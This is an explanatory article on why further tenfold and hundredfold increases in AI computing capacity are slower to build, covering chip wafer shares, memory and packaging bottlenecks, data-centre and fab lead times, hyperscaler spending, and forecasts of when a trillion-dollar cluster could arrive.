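# Why the next tenfold and hundredfold increases in AI computing capacity are harder to build than the last

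## What has to be built when computing capacity grows tenfold?

Today's AI runs on specialised chips. To train a model, a company runs thousands of these chips together for weeks or months to adjust the billions of numbers that make up the model. It then needs more chips to run the finished model for users, a process called inference. Computing capacity, or compute, is the total rate at which installed AI chips can calculate. It more than tripled each year, on average, between 2022 and the start of 2026, and many forecasts of AI progress assume that it will grow another tenfold or hundredfold.

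When AI developers were small customers of their suppliers, they could buy chips from existing factories and draw power from grids with capacity to spare. A very large customer soon uses up the spare capacity. Its suppliers then have to build new factories, machine tools and power plants and train people to work in them. The lead time, from deciding to build something to using it, is often several years.

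### The units

Chips differ so much that counting them is a poor way to measure compute. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, roughly 2 × 10^15, and multiplying by the number of chips. AI models now do much of their arithmetic with these low-precision 8-bit numbers. Google's TPU v7 has a peak speed about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is based on chip specifications, and real performance also depends on memory, the links between chips and software.

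Builders measure data centres in gigawatts. A gigawatt is about what 750,000 American homes use, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report, 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). A gigawatt of IT capacity is a gigawatt drawn by the servers, excluding cooling and conversion losses, but published figures often refer to the chips alone or to the whole site. Epoch estimates that a site draws about twice the rated power of its chips. According to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, of which the chips accounted for only 11.8.

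### One gigawatt, followed back to its suppliers

A site that draws one gigawatt can power about 700,000 H100 chips, assuming that half the power reaches the chips and each draws its rated 700 watts. Epoch AI estimates that a real site of similar size, the New Carlisle campus in Indiana that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents on 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion.

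The chips arrive inside servers, which Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble. An AI chip is a package in which one or more processors sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast form of ordinary working memory (DRAM). Nvidia designs most of these packages. In January 2026 its chips made up over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and Google's and Amazon's chips made up much of the rest. None of these companies manufactures its own processors. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced ones. It also does most of the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, using a technique it calls CoWoS. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the HBM.

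Processors and memory are both made by patterning silicon wafers, and a gigawatt's worth of chips takes thousands of wafers. The wafers pass through a fab, a factory whose clean room holds hundreds of machine tools. A handful of American, Japanese and Dutch companies make most of those tools. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines used for the finest layers, and it depends on the German firm Zeiss for their mirrors.

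The rest of the gigawatt data center is the building and its power supply. Local contractors and electricians put up the shell and install the cooling, switchgear and backup power, and no company dominates this work worldwide. The grid connection usually comes from the one utility that owns the lines in the area. It needs large transformers, and Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and GE Vernova are among the main makers. A power plant has to supply the electricity. If it burns gas, its turbine most likely comes from GE Vernova, Siemens Energy or Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. Some builders skip the grid and generate power on site, or "behind the meter".

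A data center needs both chips and power to deliver any compute, so whichever arrives last determines when it can start running. In the 2026 edition of its World Energy Outlook, the International Energy Agency (IEA) names advanced packaging, memory chips and power equipment as the bottlenecks and expects them to last for years, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Liu (2026) reports in *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* that research firms at an industry forum in October 2026 raised concerns about construction speed, immature technology and funding.

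### Stock, additions and single training runs

"AI compute tripled" can mean that the installed stock (all the chips in use at a given date) tripled, that annual additions (the chips added in a year) tripled, or that training the largest single model took three times as much calculation. These quantities grow at different speeds. IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) quotes Amazon's chief executive as saying that the company installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds. That is a rate of additions, equal to about 2.25 million chips a year, and doesn't show how many chips Amazon already had.

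Suppose annual additions to computing capacity grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, and call last year's additions A. The year before added A/2.5, the year before that A/6.25, and the total stock is about 1.67A, so 60% of the capacity in use is less than a year old. Now suppose suppliers reach a limit and additions stay at A. The stock still grows by 60% in the first year, so the limit can go unnoticed for a year or two. But a tenfold increase requires another 15A, which would take fifteen years at that pace even if chips never wore out. If chips last six years (their real lifetime is disputed), the stock levels off at 6A, or 3.6 times its starting size, and never reaches tenfold.

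A training run is measured in total operations rather than operations per second. The largest known run on Epoch's list, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The AI Index counted a world stock of 17.1 million H100-equivalents in early 2026. At its theoretical peak, that stock could complete Grok 4's training in about four hours, or in half a day at a third of peak.

That gap has let training runs grow faster than the stock. Training compute for leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020 by Epoch's estimate, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) gives 4.1 times a year since 2010. For models since 2018, Epoch attributes the growth to more chips in each cluster (1.7 times a year), longer runs (1.5 times) and faster chips (1.4 times), as reported in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. Faster chips also raise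 the world total, but bigger clusters and longer runs can come from devoting more of the existing total to one model, which has a limit. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Taking all of it would have given them a one-time increase of 3.3 to 5 times.

### How large and how fast in late 2026

The best current figure for new capacity comes from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, Epoch AI, October 2026). The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only be a lull between chip generations,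 since Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

Growth in the stock of computing capacity is slowing, as expected, because growth in additions has slowed. The stock grew by a factor of 3.3 a year from 2022 to the start of 2026, but by a factor of 2.6 between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Epoch counts chips once they are delivered, even if they are not switched on, and does not subtract retired chips, which so far make little difference.

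Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates how many long requests from AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps) the world's chips could serve at once. Largely because of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, that number rose 4.6 times in the year in which raw operations rose 2.6 times. This rate is a poor guide to the next few years, though. According to a Russian report on the finding, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Nvidia's GB300 reached only about half its modelled throughput in a test on a real model. The same report puts the gain per chip from GB300 to Rubin at 2.2 times, compared with 8 times from the older H200 to GB300.

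Single sites have grown faster than total capacity. In August 2024 the largest AI data centre, Google's at Papillion in Nebraska, held about 80,000 H100-equivalents. The record has since doubled every seven months, by Epoch AI's count, and reached about 1.1 million by the summer of 2026, if the Turkish newspaper Dünya's *Yapay zekânın gücü 7 ayda ikiye katlanıyor* is correct. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* listed SpaceX's Colossus 2 as the largest. One site can grow tenfold in two years partly because its owner concentrates chips there that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The IEA tracks 93 large AI sites whose combined capacity rose from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years and would reach about 50 on completion. Data centres of every kind have 120 gigawatts today, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, which cites the same IEA publication.

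Most of the money comes from a few hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts the 2026 capital expenditure (capex, or spending on long-lived assets) planned by all but Oracle at $720–740 billion, up from a little over $640 billion in January. Amazon plans to spend the most, about $220 billion, followed by Google at roughly $200 billion. After the third quarter, Microsoft cut its July plan by $5 billion to $170 billion, while Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion and now expects to spend $135–145 billion.

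The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Including Oracle, the total was $230 billion, and the five firms' capital spending over the first nine months of 2026 equalled 2.3% of American GDP, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Not all of this spending was on AI equipment, and some of it was outside the United States.

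Microsoft expected to spend $50 billion in the quarter but spent $45.2 billion. It attributed the difference to outside firms delivering computing capacity late, not to a change of plan. This is only one company in one quarter, but Microsoft had the money and could not spend it on schedule.

### From growth rates to years

A quantity that multiplies by g every year takes ln N ÷ ln g years to grow N-fold. Some rates that matter here:

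| Growth per year | Doubling time | Tenfold | Hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times (additions in 2023) | 5 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 3.3 times (stock, 2022 to early 2026) | 7 months | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 2.5 times (additions since 2024) | 9 months | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 2 times | 12 months | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 1.5 times | 20 months | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |

If computing capacity grows 2.5 times a year from the end of 2026, it will reach a hundredfold increase around the end of 2031. At 1.5 times a year, it will do so in 2038. Either rate would be extraordinary for heavy industry. If the growth of annual additions suddenly fell from 2.5 to 1.5 times a year, growth in total capacity would slow more gradually. Total capacity would still grow tenfold in about 4.4 years, while annual additions would take 5.7 years to do so.

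In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues apply Epoch's nine-month doubling time to the roughly 20 million AI chips in use in August 2026 and arrive at about 200 million by the end of 2028. At that rate, the total would actually reach 200 million in early 2029. More importantly, Epoch's doubling time is for computing power, which grows partly because chips improve, so capacity could grow tenfold with far fewer than 200 million chips.

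### How much of a tenfold comes from better chips

Epoch's sales data list each chip's computing power and rated wattage, so the gain can be calculated. Nvidia's A100, the chip before the H100, needs about 1,270 watts per H100-equivalent. The H100 needs 700 watts, and Google's TPU v6e, from late 2024, needs about 410. A gigawatt of chip power can therefore run 0.8 million H100-equivalents in A100s, 1.4 million in H100s or 2.4 million in TPU v6e chips.

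Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. If that continues, a tenfold increase in computing capacity over 2.5 years would need about 4.8 times the power, and a hundredfold increase over five years about 23 times. Starting from the 29.6 gigawatts of late 2025, the tenfold increase would require roughly 142 gigawatts, more than all the world's data centres have today, and the hundredfold increase nearly 700. Slower growth would require less power for the same increase because chips would have longer to improve. If capacity grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, a tenfold increase would need only 1.9 times the power.

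The saving in wafers is harder to estimate. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google with its TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them than in the previous quarter. The combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled, so each chip was on average a fifth more powerful. Over a longer period, Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips in the leading supercomputers and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6 times a year. At those rates, ten times the computing power takes a little over three times as many chips. But newer chips contain more silicon. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large processors in one package where the H100 had one, and some of its extra performance comes from the second processor. The number of wafers therefore has to grow by more than the number of chips, though still by less than tenfold.

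## Why could AI computing grow so fast while the industry was small?

The extra wafers for a tenfold increase can come from new fabs or from other customers of existing fabs. Taking over part of a phone maker's order is far quicker than building a production line, and a small industry can do it almost unnoticed. Suppose AI chips use 5% of the world's leading-edge output, and that output grows 10% a year. AI's supply can then double in six months by using all of the growth in that period, without reducing any other customer's supply. If AI chips already used 60% of output, doubling their supply would take 120% of everything the fabs make.

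### A fraction with a ceiling

The arithmetic fits on one line:

new AI compute per year = computing power per unit of chip area × total chip area produced × AI's share of that area

The growth rates of these factors multiply. Engineers can keep improving chips and companies can keep building fabs, with no limit known in advance, but AI's share of chip production cannot exceed 100%.

Suppose, in round numbers, that AI's share of leading-edge chip output rises from 5% to 60% in four years, a twelvefold increase, or a factor of 1.86 a year. If total output grows 10% a year and computing power per unit of chip area grows 35% a year, annual additions of AI compute grow by a factor of 1.86 × 1.10 × 1.35 ≈ 2.8 a year, close to the factor of 2.5 that the industry has achieved since 2024. After four years, annual additions are 58 times as large as at the start. If AI's share had stayed at 5%, they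 would have grown a little less than fivefold.

Once AI's share reaches 60%, raising it further can multiply annual additions by at most 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67, even if the fabs stop making chips for phones, laptops and ordinary servers. At the earlier pace, AI would reach that limit in ten months. Growth would then drop to 1.10 × 1.35, or about 1.5 times a year. During the boom, annual additions grew tenfold in 2.3 years. The next tenfold increase would take 4.5 years, even counting the remaining factor of 1.67, and a hundredfold increase more than ten years. To keep growing 2.8 times a year with a fixed share, the fabs would have to double their total output every year.

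Chip output could also grow without new fabs, because existing fabs do not always run full. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) cites reports that TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre lines sometimes ran at as little as 70% of capacity. Filling such a line raises its output by 43%, but only once. TSMC's 3-nanometre process, N3, no longer has that spare capacity. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that N3 will run above its nominal capacity in the second half of 2026.

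### An argument from a comment thread

The argument appeared in this form in 2025, in the comments under Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). The post itself reasoned from spending. The computing power of the largest training systems was growing by a factor of about 3.55 a year, mainly because developers spent 2.35 times as much on them each year. On that trend, a system for 2030 would cost $770 billion, and Nesov doubted that anyone would pay for it unless AI had crossed important capability thresholds by then. Once budgets stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as it got cheaper, by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

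A commenter called romeo, evidently Romeo Dean, who wrote *Compute Forecast* for the scenario *AI 2027*, suggested counting chips instead of dollars. In his version, the compute in a training run depends on computing power per unit of chip area, world chip production, the share of those chips used in the run, and the run's length. He had the first growing 1.35 times a year, the second 1.65 times and the third 1.5 times. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 3.3 times a year, close to Nesov's 3.55.

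According to romeo, production could grow that fast because AI used only 5–10% of the capacity at TSMC's leading nodes and was absorbing spare capacity as quickly as packaging and memory allowed. He called this a one-time gain. Once the spare capacity ran out, growth would depend on how fast new fabs were built, and he guessed that available compute would grow by a factor of about 1.56 a year in the long run.

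Nesov did not see why world chip supply should determine what a single company spends, and he thought a company's share of the chip market meant little unless it was very small or very large. He also questioned the label "one-time", arguing that much of the long improvement in computing hardware probably consists of one-time gains, and that people notice different ones at different times. This is a good argument against predicting that progress in chip design will end, since one improvement has followed another for decades. It is a weaker argument against predicting that growth from a rising market share will end, because a share cannot exceed 100%.

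In *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025, Dean expected AI chip production to stay below the limit set by wafer supply for some time. AI accelerators used at most 3% of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre output in 2023. He calculated that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of that capacity by 2027. He expected a wafer shortage to slow chip production only after 2027, when annual growth would fall from a factor of 1.65 to about 1.25.

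### How large is the share now?

Published figures for AI's share of wafer output run from 3% to 86%, and much of the spread comes from differences in the denominator. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-components dataset counts only the accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon and compares them with all wafers of the 3- and 5-nanometre generations. Chiam and colleagues also count the ordinary processors and networking chips around the accelerators, and compare the total with 3-nanometre (N3) output alone.

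| Year | AI's share | Counted as AI | Out of | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | at most 3% | accelerators | TSMC's 5 and 3 nm | Dean |
| 2024 | 7% | accelerators of four US designers | 5 and 3 nm | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | 10% | accelerators of four US designers | 5 and 3 nm | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | just under 60% | accelerators, host processors, networking | N3 only | Chiam and colleagues |
| 2027 (modelled) | 86% | accelerators, host processors, networking | N3 only | Chiam and colleagues |

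Epoch AI's own estimates vary with the method. Its separate estimate for 2025 was 12%, which assumed that TSMC makes the processors sixteen weeks before the finished chips ship instead of ten. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on the physical limits of the expansion, puts Nvidia alone at 20% of TSMC's capacity, which is yet another denominator.

The rise in AI's share of N3 from 10% to 60% in one year therefore overstates the growth in AI's total use of wafers. Until 2025 most AI chips came from the 5-nanometre lines, while phones and PCs dominated N3. In 2026 Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use N3, so AI's share of N3 would have jumped even if its total use of wafers had not grown. By Epoch AI's estimates, N3 made up about 41% of all 5- and 3-nanometre wafers at the end of 2025. If that mix still held, 60% of N3 would be 25% of the combined output, and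 86% would be 35%. These figures exclude AI chips still made on the 5-nanometre lines, including Nvidia's Blackwell, which Chiam and colleagues expect to outsell Rubin this year.

AI's current share of the output it can use determines how much more it can gain through reallocation. If AI takes 60%, getting the rest can increase its supply by two-thirds. If it takes a third, getting the rest could triple its supply, although many of the added wafers would come from older lines that make less efficient chips.

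Reallocation also did not account for most of the growth in AI's wafer use up to 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about 2.5 million leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, a rise of 53%. AI's share of them rose by a factor of 1.4, so AI used a little over twice as many wafers as the year before, and growth in the total contributed slightly more than growth in the share. The 10% in the worked example was much too low for that year. The 53% figure may be too high, because Epoch infers wafer numbers from TSMC's revenue at constant prices. Some of the increase also presumably came from lines that had been running part-empty. AI's rising share seems to contribute most in 2026 and 2027.

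High-bandwidth memory went through the same process earlier. Nvidia's consumption, measured in dollars, rose 2.9-fold in 2025, because the world market grew 1.9-fold and Nvidia's share of it rose 1.5-fold, from 46% to 69%. Part of that share had belonged to Chinese buyers, whom American export controls shut out in December 2024. By the last quarter of 2025, the four American designers took 97% of the world's supply, according to Epoch AI, so they could take almost no more from other buyers.

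### What phones and PCs can still give up

Processors were easier to obtain than memory or packaging in 2024 and 2025 because much of the demand for them came from outside AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that AI companies could outbid phone makers for wafers instead of waiting for a new fab. Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers than all four AI chip designers combined.

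Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, claims in the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that AI can no longer grow by taking over chip manufacturing capacity from phones and PCs. He says those products used to make up most of the semiconductor industry, but Nvidia has become the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix.

His own firm's model does not go quite so far. In it, AI's share of N3 would rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027, which is still an increase of more than 1.4 times. After that, the share could grow by a factor of only 1.16 before reaching 100%.

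Chiam and colleagues also calculate that phone chips will use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. A quarter of those wafers would make about 700,000 more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7, if enough memory and packaging were available. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin capacity needs 55,000 N3 wafers, so the entire phone allocation would supply about eight gigawatts. He expects the United States alone to add roughly twenty in 2026. Even if phone chips stopped using N3 entirely, the freed wafers would cover less than half a year of American construction.

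A more realistic shift is much smaller. Expensive memory is raising the price of phones, and SemiAnalysis sees signs that phone sales will fall by a little over 10% instead of growing slightly. If phone makers cut their N3 orders in proportion, they would free enough wafers for about one gigawatt of AI chips.

Some of the remaining customers will also keep their place, so in practice AI's share of wafers will stay below 100%. Apple is leaving N3 lines to others as it moves to the newer 2-nanometre process, but AI chips will follow it there and compete for wafers again. TSMC also considers more than how fast a customer is growing. According to Patel, it is keener to make Amazon's general-purpose Graviton processors than its Trainium AI chips, because it considers ordinary processors a steadier business.

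### Rented servers, grid connections and old factories

An AI developer can also take over chips that are already running. Many cloud companies rented out their H100s in 2023 and 2024 on contracts of a few years or less. As those contracts expire, the chips go to the highest bidder. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and operate over five years, by Patel's figures, and some AI labs have agreed to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for another two or three years. He says competition from newer Blackwell chips would have pushed the price down to about $1 if they were plentiful.

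Chiam and colleagues asked every small cloud company they knew for a modest cluster and found that other customers had already booked everything. When a lab takes over a cluster from another customer, it gains compute but the world total doesn't change. Leading companies can outgrow the industry this way for a while. Dean forecast that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25 times a year to the end of 2027 and that the leading company's share would grow 1.5 times a year, so that company's compute would grow 3.4 times a year. He expected the share to reach about 20%, after which it could grow at most fivefold before the company had all the AI chips in the world.

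AI companies have taken similar shortcuts with land, buildings and grid connections. xAI put its first large cluster, Colossus, in a disused Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis. The bitcoin miner Core Scientific provided halls and power connections to CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI servers. Reusing these sites saved the time needed to put up a new building or wait for a utility to connect it. But disused factories and surplus mining halls are few, and most can supply only a small fraction of a gigawatt.

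Patel says chipmakers could shift production from phones and PCs to AI, whereas the supply chains for power, data centres and advanced packaging had to be built from scratch. By his account, those industries reached a crisis first because they had less capacity to reallocate, and the chip industry is in one now.

### When one buyer is large enough to move the market

Economists describe how readily producers respond to price with the elasticity of supply: the percentage by which the quantity rises when the price rises by 1%. A small buyer sees a very elastic supply even when the factories are full, because a slightly higher bid draws goods away from everyone else. As the buyer grows, there are fewer others to draw from. For a buyer with share s of the market, the elasticity is

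(E + (1 − s) × D) ÷ s

where E is the elasticity of total output and D is the percentage by which the other customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%.

Suppose that fabs can hardly expand within a year, so that E is 0.1, and that D is 0.5. These values are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. If AI companies buy 5% of the chips, they face an elasticity of 11.5 and can get 10% more chips by paying about 0.9% more per chip. At a 60% share, the elasticity is 0.5, and getting 10% more chips raises the price by about 20%. At 86%, it raises the price by about 50%. As the share approaches 100%, the other customers' effect on the elasticity disappears and the elasticity approaches E.

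Memory makers have done much the same, raising their prices steeply. TSMC has not, according to Patel, so its customers compete for a place in the queue. Nvidia placed early orders that it could not cancel. Google asked for more after demand for its Gemini models jumped in late 2025, but TSMC could offer it only perhaps 5–10% more for 2026. Google has since had to fill some of its data centres with Nvidia's chips because it cannot get enough of its own. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has acknowledged that chips, not power, are in short supply.

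Over several years E is larger, since high prices and full order books give suppliers a reason to build. They could also afford to. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone could pay for everything TSMC invested in the previous three years. Packaging shows that output can accelerate even when there are almost no other customers to displace. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips took 98% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2024, yet TSMC raised that capacity nearly fivefold, from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. But packaging is a much simpler process than making the chips, and a fab takes two to three years to build.

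## Why does each further tenfold take longer to build?

Larger orders require expansion further back in the supply chain. A company can rent a few thousand chips within days, but an order for tens of millions has to wait for new fabs. In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in an AI company's compute adds about a year to the lead time. They expected growth in compute to slow soon as a result.

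### A ladder of lead times

Edelman and Ho sorted the constraints by how much a single company has to invest in compute before it runs into them.

| What the company has to do | Its investment in compute | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
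| Upgrade a fab | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Most of these estimates are based on a few examples. Google Cloud needs at most three days' notice to reserve up to 1,024 of its TPU chips for a customer. Meta needed six months to add 10,000 A100 chips to its own cluster. Timelines for very large sites vary. The developer Crusoe planned to have 1.2 gigawatts running in Abilene, Texas, two years after breaking ground, while Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will take four or five years to pass 1.5 gigawatts. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Edelman and Ho chose values near the low end for both very large sites and power plants, partly because big sites are built in phases.

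A straight line through the midpoints of the build times, plotted against the logarithm of the investment, rises by 1.0 year for each tenfold increase in investment. Without the new fab, which is at the top of the range, it rises by only about nine months, so the result depends a good deal on that one point.

No AI developer has yet spent $300 billion on its own compute. But fabs supply all of them, and four hyperscalers alone plan to spend more than $700 billion this year. Even if a large part of that goes to things other than compute, the industry as a whole has probably already reached $300 billion.

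Later measurements of the data-centre rungs roughly agree with the table. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the large sites in Epoch AI's database take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI counts from when land clearing or construction begins, so these figures exclude the time spent finding a site, negotiating for power and doing most of the permitting.

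### Why investors build in steps

A long lead time does not by itself slow growth. If every delivery takes three years and a company orders 2.5 times as much each year, its deliveries also grow 2.5-fold a year, three years behind its orders. Growth slows if lead times get longer, and it slows much more if the company stops ordering while it waits for deliveries.

Edelman and Ho think companies will wait before building more, because nobody knows how much the extra compute will earn. xAI spent nearly $10 billion on hardware for the second phase of its Colossus cluster, and a thousand times as much compute would cost at least $10 trillion. Investors have not been willing to spend on that scale. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. In some economic models, the best choice is to spend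 trillions immediately. One, called GATE, puts the best investment today at $25 trillion, a figure Edelman and Ho call dubious.

The cheaper approach is to grow tenfold, see what the new capacity earns, and then decide about the next tenfold. Suppose the market turns out to support a hundredfold increase over that $10 billion but no more. An investor who paid for a thousandfold increase at the outset has wasted $9 trillion, while one who went up in tenfold steps stops at $1 trillion and has lost little except time. But the company learns what each step earns only after it has built the capacity and put it to use, so a longer lead time also delays the next decision.

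Edelman and Ho concede that investors may find ways to judge returns sooner. Benchmarks might track economic value more closely, or researchers might find scaling laws for productivity like the existing ones for model performance.

### From 2030 to 2035

Edelman and Ho's main forecast is that longer lead times would delay a trillion-dollar cluster to around 2035. They start from OpenAI, which they estimate had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was multiplying it by 2.2 each year. They take that rate from the company's annual compute spending, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Without longer lead times, $15 billion growing at that rate would become a trillion after ln(1,000 ÷ 15) ÷ ln 2.2 ≈ 5.3 years, or in late 2030.

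One added year per tenfold does not obviously produce a five-year delay. A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, or 1.82 tenfold increases. If each tenfold adds a year, and each added year delays the company only once, the cluster arrives 1.8 years late, in the second half of 2032.

Edelman and Ho say that the delays accumulate, but they give no formula. One rule that comes out at their date is that multiplying the stock by 2.2 takes one year at the start, plus one more year for every tenfold gained since. If x is the number of tenfolds gained so far, the total time is

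∫ (1 + x) ÷ log₁₀ 2.2 dx, from x = 0 to x = 1.82, ≈ 10.2 years

This puts the trillion-dollar cluster in late 2035. Calculating in whole steps instead of continuously gives 9.3 years, which also falls around the turn of 2035.

The two calculations assume different ways of ordering. If a company keeps placing bigger orders while earlier ones are still under construction, each lengthening of the lead time slows its growth only once. Its growth drops from 2.2 to 1.8 times a year and stays there, so each tenfold increase takes 3.9 years instead of 2.9. If a company waits for each step to finish before ordering the next, the longer lead time delays it again at every step. Its first tenfold increase takes 4.4 years and its second takes 7.3. By the time it owns a trillion dollars' worth of compute, it is growing by only a third each year.

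So 2035 follows only if companies wait for results almost every time, and in practice they don't. Anthropic signed agreements with Amazon and Google in April 2026 for several more gigawatts, which will arrive over several years, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It signed for all of them before seeing what the first would earn. Given Edelman and Ho's starting figures, a date between 2032 and 2035 seems more likely than 2035 itself.

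The size of the added delay is uncertain too. Near the end of their article, Edelman and Ho write that lead times might grow by only 4 months per tenfold "instead of 8 months", although they have used a year everywhere else. They don't explain the 8. It matters for the date:

| Added lead time per tenfold | Trillion-dollar cluster if each delay counts once | If delays accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| none | late 2030 | late 2030 |
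| 4 months | mid-2031 | mid-2032 |
| 8 months | early 2032 | early 2034 |
| 12 months | second half of 2032 | late 2035 |

### What has happened since the forecast

OpenAI's growth has so far sped up. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Growth of 2.2 times a year from $15 billion would have meant about $33 billion, even with no delays. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. If growth starts at threefold a year, the plain trend gives a trillion-dollar cluster in the spring of 2029, and the accumulating rule gives one in the autumn of 2032.

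This is evidence against the forecast's dates but weak evidence about lead times, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute. Cloud companies decided to build the data centres some time ago, and the two developers are renting a growing share of them. Epoch AI calculates that if the two began with 20% of the world's AI compute and grew a third faster than the total, they would use about 80% of it within five years, leaving little more to take over.

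OpenAI's own plans point to somewhat slower growth. It ended 2023, 2024 and 2025 with 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity, tripling each year, and forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If it has 12 gigawatts at the end of that year, its capacity will have grown 2.5 times a year from 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) converted OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts into computing power and found that OpenAI's computing power would grow at its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. OpenAI may well have changed those forecasts since.

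Training runs can keep growing faster than the stock of AI computing capacity for a while. In 2025, Edelman and Ho thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two.

### Can companies shorten the wait?

The best-known counterexample is xAI's Colossus, which began as a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Elon Musk announced in September 2024 that it was online, and Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying it took 122 days "from start to finish." Others had told xAI that the job would take two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. By Epoch AI's count, the cluster had doubled to 200,000 H100-equivalents by February 2025.

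xAI saved much of that time by using an existing factory building, and it bought chips that Nvidia was already making. Colossus is therefore good evidence that a determined company can shorten the data-centre rungs of the ladder. It tells us nothing about how fast anyone can build a fab.

Even xAI needs longer for larger sites. It aimed to bring Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus, to a gigawatt in 12 months, the fastest schedule among five gigawatt sites due in 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Colossus needed about 300 megawatts after it doubled in size, so its original 100,000 chips presumably needed about 150. Going from 150 megawatts in four months to 1,000 in twelve implies roughly ten extra months per tenfold increase. That is close to Edelman and Ho's rule, but two sites are weak evidence, and the figure for Colossus 2 is a target.

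Phased construction is probably a stronger reply. A very large site consists of several buildings, and the owner can switch on the first while contractors are still working on the others. This brings in capacity and revenue early, so investors have something to judge long before the whole site is ready. Edelman and Ho caution that a builder may want to learn from the first building before starting the next, which would prevent the phases from fully overlapping.

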